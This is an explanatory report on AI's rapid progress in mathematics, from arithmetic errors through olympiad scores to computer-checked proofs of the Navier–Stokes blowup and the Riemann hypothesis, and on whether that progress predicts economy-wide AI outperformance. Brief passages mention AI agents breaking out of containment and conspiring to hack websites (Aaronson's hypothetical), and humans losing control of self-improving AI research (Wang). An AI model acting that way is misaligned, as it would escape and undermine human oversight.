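# AI's rapid progress in mathematics as evidence that it may soon outperform humans across the economy

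## What is the argument, and which steps does it rest on?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved at mathematics very quickly, and many people treat this as evidence that it may soon outperform humans across the economy. The best-known result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI system. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

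People conclude from results like this one that AI will soon do most paid work better or more cheaply than humans can. Some add that competition will then push companies to hand their decisions to AI, because companies that leave decisions to their managers will lose to rivals that don't. These conclusions depend on several steps beyond the mathematics, and people who agree about the mathematics often disagree about those steps.

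### The systems behind the results

A language model is an AI system that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are examples. Early language models answered immediately, which made arithmetic harder because they couldn't first write down intermediate steps, as a person writes down the carries when adding two long numbers. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out a long series of such steps before it answers.

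An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot asked about a bug in a program explains how to fix it, while an agent opens the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare one system with another, or with people who have taken the same test. The Riemann hypothesis was never a benchmark problem, because nobody had an answer to mark against. The evidence of AI's progress in mathematics includes both test scores and solutions to open problems.

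### Five claims

Written out in full, the argument has five parts:

1. AI went from failing at arithmetic to doing expert mathematics in a few years.
2. Informed people did not expect this.
3. Mathematics is a fair sample of hard thinking, so AI will make similar gains in other fields.
4. AI will then do most paid work better or more cheaply than people.
5. Firms that delegate decisions to AI will outcompete firms that do not.

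Claims 1 and 2 concern the past, and anyone can check them against dated results and dated forecasts. The other three are predictions.

Few people defend all five steps at once. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel covers much of the argument, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, summarizes the history. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. In 2026 OpenAI's system took 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. People who doubt the conclusion tell the history in much the same way. Mukunda (2026),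 in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, counts just three years from OpenAI's statement that its models were good at grade-school mathematics to its announcement of the Navier–Stokes solution.

The argument depends on the gains in mathematics having been a surprise. If everybody had expected them, forecasts for medicine or law would already take them into account, and the news would change little. But if informed people badly underestimated progress in mathematics, their expectations for other fields may be too low as well. Patel says that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in virtually every field, at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a similar remark about forecasters in general by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a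 writer who has warned about advanced AI for decades. Yudkowsky said that a week before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, they still expected a proof in 2035.

Claim 3 has two forms that are easy to confuse. In the direct form, hard thinking is much the same everywhere, so whatever made AI good at proofs will make it good at contracts and diagnoses. Patel's version is indirect. He thinks mathematics is a preview of research on AI itself, because both fields reward enormous persistence and a knack for combining ideas from neighbouring areas. Once AI can do AI research, he expects it to build successors that are good at everything else, a process known as recursive self-improvement. This version requires only AI research to resemble mathematics, not fields like contract law.

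Yudkowsky's version of the argument is limited to tasks that can be tested. He writes that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". He is worried because he counts making better AI among those things. Whether most paid work can also be definitely tested is a separate question.

### Three meanings of "outperform"

The meaning of "outperform" tends to change between the first claim and the fourth. It can mean scoring higher on a test, or doing better or cheaper work on a paid task, such as preparing a tax return or fixing software. It can also mean replacing people, so that employers stop hiring for a whole occupation.

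A model might beat nearly all accountants in a professional exam and still prepare worse tax returns than they do, because the exam supplies every figure, while real clients forget receipts. Even if the model prepared better returns, accountants may still have plenty of work, since somebody has to get the figures from the client, argue with the tax office and sign the form. On the other hand, a model whose returns are slightly worse but cost a hundredth as much may win the business anyway, which is why claim 4 includes the words "or more cheaply".

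Patel is confident about 2030, but he insists that having an ability is different from being able to do a job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) calls it naive to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. He says current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on the gap between tasks and occupations. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later note, he distinguishes four things that people treat as equivalent: handing a task to AI, automating the task, automating the process that contains it, and faster progress overall. He gives the example of software, where a year earlier many people hoped or feared that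 engineers would become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since basically reached that point, he writes, and they still need engineers. They ship software moderately faster, and he finds the benefit to users unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify but still necessary.

### Wang, Aaronson and Gans

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published a post called "Superintelligence is Arriving" on 22 November 2026, two days after the Riemann proof. Sola (2026), in *La superintelligence arrive*, traces the post's reasoning from AI's results in mathematics contests in late 2024. Mathematics is Wang's main evidence, but The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reports that he also cited advances in coding, cyber capabilities and agents.

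Wang's central inference, as reported in The Express Tribune's *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), is that if AI can help to solve a problem as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the main constraints left are specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that the obstacles are "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". "Plumbing" here means roughly whatever connects a model to the place where the work happens, such as data and tools. Wang also called building an atomic bomb "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis", which puts intellectual problems on a single scale of difficulty. On this view, a system that has solved the hardest problems is clever enough for the others but lacks access and experience.

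Wang goes on to predict that models will be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of that process if nobody constrains it. He does not conclude that people must give way. According to Lichtenberg, he described as "lazy thinking" the view in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left to solve. He wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and after an angry public reaction he added that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence that leaders can choose, he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by months. A handover of society is a bigger thing than a firm letting software set its prices, but Wang's denial bears on claim 5 all the same, because that claim leaves managers very little choice. (Some reports of his post were behind the news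 on the proof. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, described it as unchecked two days after the Lean community had certified it.)

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, had made a different case in September, a week after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement and before the Riemann proof. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many others said the wildly implausible part of an AI takeover was that it would come without warning. They said people would first see AI agents break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, then see AI solve major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, and that would be the time to panic. He thinks his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would gladly have endorsed this. He writes that his present view is just the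 sceptical view of 2006 with the news of 2026 added.

That reasoning has force because sceptics chose the test themselves, before anyone knew the result. It does not require mathematics to resemble law or medicine. Aaronson calls it a shell game when people respond to each success by naming a harder test. He says the Singularity, the point at which AI progress runs away from human control or understanding, "has already started; it's just wildly unevenly distributed", and notes that he still unloads his own dishwasher. His comments on work are mostly about his own profession. He does not expect that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem, and he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers.

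On 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, the economist Joshua Gans wrote in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* that mathematicians were the first significant group to feel AI's disruption (Gans, 2026). He excluded programmers because, he argued, they had already embraced computers. He predicted that nearly every knowledge worker would face the same disruption within a year or so.

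Gans uses "disruption" to mean that jobs are split into tasks and recombined differently. For example, before a chatbot can write a letter, somebody has to decide what it should say and to whom, and afterwards somebody has to decide to send it and take responsibility for it. Gans calls these the "bookend" tasks. In OpenAI's case, mathematicians had already done the opening task by posing the conjectures, so the company only had to point its agents at them. The closing task still needs trained people, who check that a proof settles the question actually at issue. He is less sure about the opening task in the long run. Mathematicians pose conjectures partly to have results ready for whoever may need them, and if proofs become quick to get, people could request the mathematics when a problem arises. He expects human expertise to concentrate on signing off on results.

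### How one claim can hold while the next fails

If forecasters had correctly predicted AI's progress in mathematics, the history in claim 1 would still be true, but the argument would no longer give a reason to distrust forecasts about other fields.

AI's rapid progress could also be a real surprise and still be limited to mathematics. Lin (2026), in *Intelligence as Infrastructure*, notes that computers overtook the top chess players in 1997 and the top Go players in 2016, and most mathematicians saw no reason to look for other work. Lin thinks, however, that the prospect of self-improving AI makes the present case new in other respects. According to Mukunda, success might be limited to certain fields because mathematics, coding and weather forecasting all offer plenty of training data, fast feedback and clear right and wrong answers, while much other work doesn't.

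Even if AI comes to reason about tumours as well as it reasons about primes, experiments on living things will still take years, so better reasoning may not produce cures nearly as fast as it produces proofs. Mukunda and Wang use the atomic bomb to support opposite views. Wang considers it an easy intellectual problem. Mukunda cites a historian's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Both say that experiments are needed as well as intelligence, but Wang counts them among the obstacles that remain after the hard part is done, while Mukunda thinks they may be most of the work.

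Finally, AI could do most paid work more cheaply than people while managers still made firms' decisions. A company can buy analysis from an AI and have a manager approve the decision, which is roughly what Gans expects. Claim 5 therefore also requires that waiting for a manager's approval reduces speed or quality enough for a rival without that step to win.

Doubts about separate steps compound. For example, someone who is certain of claim 1 and gives each later claim an illustrative 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of all five at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Firms might also end up delegating their decisions for reasons unrelated to mathematics, so 41% is not the chance that they will do so.

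## How did AI get from failing at arithmetic to proving famous conjectures?

The evidence for claim 1 starts in 2020 with sums that schoolchildren do on paper. For the next five years it is mostly test scores, and several of the tests also have human scores. In 2026 AI systems began to prove statements that no mathematician had proved, and those results had to be checked differently.

### Arithmetic in 2020

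GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate between languages and write short news stories that readers could barely tell from human work. Its developers also gave it ten arithmetic tests of 2,000 random questions each and counted only exact answers as correct. One question from the hardest addition test was "What is 65360 plus 16204?" (the answer is 81564).

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that after seeing some solved examples, the model correctly answered all of the two-digit additions, 80% of the three-digit ones, about a quarter of the four-digit ones and only 9–10% of the five-digit ones. Without examples, it got just 4% of the four-digit additions right.

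Multiplication was harder still. GPT-3 correctly multiplied two-digit numbers, such as 95 × 45, 29% of the time. It had to answer straight away, without first writing down 95 × 40 and 95 × 5. It solved 21% of one-digit problems with two operations, such as 6 + (4 × 8).

Even these low scores could have overstated GPT-3's ability if it had memorised sums from its training text. Its developers searched that text for their three-digit test questions and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They looked for only two ways of writing each sum, so they may have missed some. But GPT-3 also often failed to carry a 1, as a child might, so it seems to have been calculating the answers, though badly.

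### High-school competition problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the next test, which was much harder. The MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 reserved for testing. Every problem in the dataset has a single final answer, so a computer can do the marking.

In one of the problems, Tom has three identical yellow marbles, one red, one green and one blue, and the task is to count the different pairs he can pick. He can pick two yellows in one way, or two different colours out of four in six ways, so the answer is seven. The arithmetic is trivial, but it is harder to notice that the identical yellow marbles create two separate cases.

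Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, with extra training on millions of mathematics exercises. GPT-3, without that training, scored 5.2% when shown a few solved examples. Even on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, no model scored above about 15%.

The researchers also gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A student who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. Only six people took part, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 40% and 6.9% is too wide to be explained by the small sample.

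In 2021, the researchers found that models were less accurate when they wrote out a solution before answering, which looks odd now. They also calculated that if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to score 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹ parameters.

Google passed 40% in June 2022 with Minerva, a model with about 540 billion parameters. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports that Minerva scored 50.3%, when the best published result had been 6.9%. A smaller version of Minerva solved a problem asking where a line crosses the y-axis if it passes through (5, 10) and is parallel to y = 4x + 6. Parallel lines have the same slope, so the line is y = 4x + b, and substituting the point gives b = −10.

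The jump was somewhat less sudden than it looks from those two scores. Minerva got 50.3% by trying each problem 64 times and submitting its most frequent answer. With one try it got 33.6%. The same researchers tested a recent OpenAI model, which got 19.1%, so part of the improvement had happened before anyone published that model's score. They marked only the final answer, so a model could get credit for a right answer with faulty working.

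*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best score on MATH by 30 June 2023 was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 with further training on mathematics. Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts of progress on the benchmark, so he had to be strict about what counted. He excluded a result about ten points higher from the same work because that system was trained on data the rules did not allow. A reader then pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% with a tool for running code, but this didn't count either because the rules excluded calculators. A contestant with a computer can sometimes find the answer by trying a thousand possibilities.

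In September 2024, OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its new model, o1, had scored 94.8% on MATH. The company wrote that the best models now did so well on the benchmark that it was no longer useful for distinguishing between them, a condition known as saturation. MATH had reached that point in three and a half years.

### From the AIME to the olympiad

OpenAI therefore also tested o1, its first reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Each paper has 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is nearly useless. One of the easier questions that year was to find xy, given that x and y are both greater than 1, x · logₓ(y) = 10 and 4y · log_y(x) = 10. Because logₓ(y) and log_y(x) always multiply to 1, multiplying the two equations together gives 4xy = 100, so xy is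 25. This avoids the messy work of finding x and y separately.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 questions. With one attempt at each question, o1 solved 11.1. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 12.5, and using a separate scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 13.9. OpenAI used the 13.9 score when it compared o1 with the top 500 students in the country.

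Unlike the AIME, where still only the final number is graded, the IMO requires proofs. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each, and a correct answer without a convincing argument earns little.

Two months before the o1 announcement, Google DeepMind had tried that year's IMO problems with two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points. A gold medal required 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. One of the two markers was Timothy Gowers, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He called one of the systems' constructions "well beyond what I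 thought was state of the art".

The geometry problem was to prove that two angles always add up to 180 degrees in a figure built from a triangle, a circle inside it and a circle around it. AlphaGeometry 2 solved it in 19 seconds. It added a point to the diagram, which created several pairs of triangles with the same shape, and the result followed from these pairs.

But people had first translated the problems by hand into a formal language that the systems could process. The systems also had far more time than the students. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. They solved neither problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. However, AlphaProof solved the hardest problem in the competition, which only five students managed.

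A year later, AI no longer needed either kind of help. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and it finished within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems for 35 points, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the IMO's coordinators marked its work by the same criteria as the students' solutions. OpenAI's system also scored 35.

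The first problem of 2025 illustrates the level of difficulty. A line is called "sunny" if it is not parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. For a given whole number n of at least 3, n different lines together pass through every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. The answer is 0, 1 or 3, whatever the value of n. Trying small cases may be enough to guess this, but the marks are for proving that no arrangement, for any n, has exactly two sunny lines or more than three.

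The IMO certified Google's answers but not the system that produced them. Luong and Lockhart write that their team had given the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on approaching IMO questions. Many contestants spend years preparing with similar material, so having it seems a smaller advantage than three days of computing.

In July 2026, RedNote, a Chinese social media company, got the maximum IMO score of 42 with a model named dots-note-3.0. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes the model as the lightest of a family of three. Huawei also announced a perfect score (*AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*, The Standard). Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them (*Наздогнав людей*, InternetUA, 2026). The companies received the problems after the students had sat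 the exam, and RedNote said that the rules banned human help during the test and that the organisers marked its solutions. Deedy Das, an investor, said he had tried the same problems on four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that all four scored 42. His test is weaker evidence because it was outside the official process, but it suggests that the IMO was close to saturation as well.

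| Date | Test | AI score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Five-digit addition | 9–10% (GPT-3) | None measured |
| March 2021 | MATH | 6.9% (GPT-2) | 40% to 90% for six university students |
| June 2022 | MATH | 50.3% (Minerva, 64 tries per problem) | As above |
| June 2023 | MATH | 69.6% (version of GPT-4) | As above |
| July 2024 | IMO | 28 of 42 (AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, up to three days per problem) | Gold from 29 points, reached by 58 of 609 |
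| September 2024 | MATH | 94.8% (o1) | 40% to 90% for six university students |
| September 2024 | AIME | 74% with one try, 93% choosing from 1,000 (o1) | 93% is among the top 500 US students |
| July 2025 | IMO | 35 of 42 (Google DeepMind, OpenAI) | About 8% win gold; five students scored 42 |
| July 2026 | IMO | 42 of 42 (RedNote, Huawei) | Seven of 666 students scored 42 |

### The sums they still got wrong

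Models from the generation that won the gold medals still made mistakes when adding long numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on adding two random numbers of equal length, from one digit to a hundred, with instructions to write just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most of the models already made a noticeable share of mistakes with 20-digit numbers.

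Most of the errors were of two kinds. In one, the model misaligned the numbers, for example by adding 555555 and 123456 as if the second number were 1234560. This was partly due to how models process digits. GPT-5 reads them in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. In the other, the model carried incorrectly, typically in a column that added up to 9 or 10, near the threshold for carrying.

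The carrying errors behaved as if they were independent. If a model has a chance p of making an error at each close call, and a sum contains n close calls, its chance of getting them all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A small error rate at each step therefore becomes a large one over a long sum. With an illustrative 2% risk and 20 close calls, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

Gemini did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. It still failed occasionally, when it didn't use the program or copied the result incorrectly. So the weakness matters little if the model can use a computer. But it does show that the models, unlike a student, moved on to harder mathematics before they had mastered the easier kind. Bie and colleagues found that some models were even better at certain longer sums than at shorter ones.

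### Fluid flow and fast multiplication

The research problems that AI systems began to settle in 2026 included some that mathematicians had considered among the hardest.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water or air moves. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the Millennium Problem allows. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*.

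How much people contributed is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge and had not yet published. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing of this work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. The computer check shows only that the proof is correct, not where the method came from. If Buckmaster's account is correct, the agents completed an approach that people had found, and the 88 hours don't include the time those people spent finding it.

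When an outside force is allowed, a mathematician can choose one that drives the fluid towards blowup. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the fluid can also blow up without an outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they proved the same for the related Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, wrote about both results that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. AI again did much of the work, and both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

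On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 papers. As Gans noted, mathematicians had already supplied the conjectures. The results included new methods for two very common calculations, one of which is multiplying large whole numbers. The method taught in school multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two numbers with a million digits each need about a trillion steps. Faster methods need roughly n log n steps for n digits, or around 20 million for a million digits, ignoring constant factors. David Harvey, a mathematician who works on multiplication, wrote in a note that month that experts widely believed this to be the limit. OpenAI's algorithm needs very slightly fewer steps.

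The other is the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. OpenAI's October method for it was also only slightly faster than n log n. On 24 November the company proved that the minimum number of steps is about n times the square root of log n in the standard model of such calculations. In that model, each step combines earlier values by addition and scaling. For a million data points, the minimum is about 4.5 million steps instead of 20 million, again ignoring constants. A computer has checked that proof in Lean.

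### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are 78,498 primes below one million. A nineteenth-century formula estimates this count without finding any primes and gives about 78,628, an error of about 130. The Riemann hypothesis in effect limits how large this error can ever be. If it is true, the error for the primes up to x is always less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) once x is above 2,657, which comes to about 550 for one million. Before November, mathematicians could prove only much weaker limits.

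Riemann himself stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, which he extended to complex numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Some are easy to find and of little interest. The hypothesis, as stated in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), is that all the others lie on a single line, where the real part of s is ½. Computers had found the first trillions of them on that line, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the rest are there too.

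Maier writes that people announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year and that almost all of them are wrong. Alpöge's announcement was unusual because he posted a four-page note and the Lean code instead of a paper. No human could referee 17 million lines of code in the usual way, so the question became what a computer check guarantees.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in four parts. They first confirmed that the statement was the right one. It was already in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts in number theory had examined it. Then dozens of people confirmed on their own machines that the code compiles.

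Their third check guarded against a less obvious error. Somewhere in 17 million lines, a programmer or an AI could define a term slightly differently and prove something else under the same name. The community therefore wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Finally, they ran the proof through several checking programs written by different people in different programming languages, so a bug in one would be unlikely to appear in all the others.

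Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof himself and documents the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 files compiled. The proof assumed nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden unproved assumption. A checking program independent of Lean's own found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. Rubinstein used Claude to run these checks, but he published the scripts so that anyone can repeat them.

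His page also covers a stronger result in the same code, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. This hypothesis makes the same claim for a whole family of functions related to zeta, which describe how primes divide among different groups, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. A shortened proof followed on 25 November, with 76,000 lines of code instead of 17 million, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

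Alpöge, a number theorist, contributed substantially, at least early on. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The proof also draws on much earlier human work, including the published results used in the Lean code, which Rubinstein has listed, and Mathlib, which volunteers have spent years building. Nobody has yet shown that Claude could have produced the proof given only the question.

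### What is still open

Several Millennium Problems were still unsolved at the start of December 2026. The best known is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Completing a large sudoku seems much harder than checking a finished one, but nobody has proved that it must be. The Hodge conjecture, about which features of a geometric space come from polynomial equations, is also open. So is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, about the solutions in fractions of certain cubic equations called elliptic curves. OpenAI has published partial results on both of these conjectures.

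Progress on elliptic curves has been less dramatic. A curve's "rank" measures how rich its supply of solutions is. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explained in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. Mathematicians still don't know whether there is a limit to how high ranks can go.

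Some mathematicians object to keeping score this way at all. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medalists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the past, a solution usually brought understanding with it, because somebody had to understand why a hard theorem was true in order to prove it, and others could learn why from the paper.

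Rubinstein is writing a guide for human readers to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with help from Claude and from OpenAI's and Google's systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November does not yet prove the main inequality, on which everything depends. It reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

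## Why did mathematics improve so quickly?

Models got sums wrong in 2020 and wrote proofs in 2026. In between, developers changed what models learn from, how they practise and how much they compute before answering. Most of these changes exploit particular features of mathematics, so the methods are a better guide than the scores to how far similar progress will extend to other work.

### Why sums were hard

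Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into chunks called tokens, and the model treats each token as a unit rather than reading numbers digit by digit. GPT-3's tokens were strings of characters that appeared often in its training text, so numbers were split inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but none for 711. A model with that vocabulary receives 710 as one token and 711 as two or three, and nothing about the tokens indicates that the numbers are consecutive.

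GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers more regularly, into groups of three, but they started from the left. The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 became 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36, so the groups in the answer didn't line up with those in the question. Singh and Strouse fixed this by adding commas, as in 8,302,080, which forced the groups to start from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on additions of this size rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the improvement wasn't just due to the models being more used to seeing commas.

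When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 did worst if the answer had more digits than either number being added. It got only about 8% of those sums right, and nearly every wrong answer had a wrong fourth digit, the first digit of the second chunk. Chunking probably also explains many of the misaligned additions that Bie and colleagues found in later models.

Having to answer in one pass made sums even harder for models. A model writes a number from left to right, but carries move from right to left, so it has to work out the whole sum before writing the first digit.

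Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, asked GPT-5.2 for 127 × 82 and told it to reply with only the number. It replied 10314. With written steps, the calculation is:

- 127 × 80 = 10160
- 127 × 2 = 254
- 10160 + 254 = 10414

In the last line, the tens column adds up to 11, so a 1 carries into the hundreds column and makes it 4. GPT-5.2 had a 3 there, the digit you get if you forget the carry, but nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model made that mistake. When the model writes out the steps, each line involves only a few digits, and it can reread earlier results instead of keeping track of them all at once.

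Multiplication gets harder quickly as numbers get longer because every digit of one number must be multiplied by every digit of the other. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 of these smaller multiplications, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones.

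Written steps can help even if the model later stops writing them. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes models that failed at four-digit multiplication despite direct training on it, because they didn't learn to combine digits that are far apart. The researchers trained another model with the steps written out, then gradually removed them. This model learned to store partial results internally and retrieve them later, and it reached perfect accuracy.

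But each step has to be small enough for the model to do correctly. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a very small model multiplying 983 × 43 correctly wrote partial products such as 900 × 40 = 36000 and 80 × 3 = 240, but failed at the last line, where it had to add them all at once. It scored zero on multi-digit multiplication.

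### Do current models still slip?

In 2025 a chatbot could still get a simple multiplication wrong. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, an article about that year's gold-medal scores, shows ChatGPT giving 22,325,364 for 4596 × 4859. The correct answer is 22,331,964, about 0.03% higher. This ChatGPT model was not the experimental one that had reached the gold-medal standard.

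Reasoning models had already improved at multiplication. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told AIhub in *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit multiplication, while the reasoning model o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits.

The best models of 2026 seem to have got past that too. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) is an informal test of seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 up to two nine-digit numbers, with five attempts at each. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 right. No model had passed the nine-digit problem in May 2025, but the marking program had rounded the correct answer, so the comparison is unreliable. Models could also have memorised the answer to that problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, because it is well known.

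These scores don't measure how well the same models would do under Sato's rule of no written working, because some models in the original run wrote out their working. For example, o3-mini replaced 8901234 with 9000000 − 98766 to make the multiplication easier.

Small models that answer immediately are still poor at multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on problems of up to three digits by four, and they got between 25% and 61% right. When one model, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model seems to calculate some properties of the answer more reliably than the answer itself.

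### Larger models and more mathematical text

Minerva's jump in score on the MATH dataset in 2022 came partly from its training data. Google started with PaLM, a general language model, and trained it further on web pages and research papers with a lot of mathematics. Cleaning a web page for training can easily destroy its formulas, so Lewkowycz and colleagues took care to preserve them.

Increasing PaLM from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters raised its score on MATH from 1.5% to 8.8%. Further training on mathematical text raised the small model's score to 14.1%, which is higher than the large model's score without that training. The large model scored 33.6% with it. On grade-school word problems, however, the training raised the large model's score only from 56.5% to 58.8%, perhaps because PaLM could already do most of the mathematics they require.

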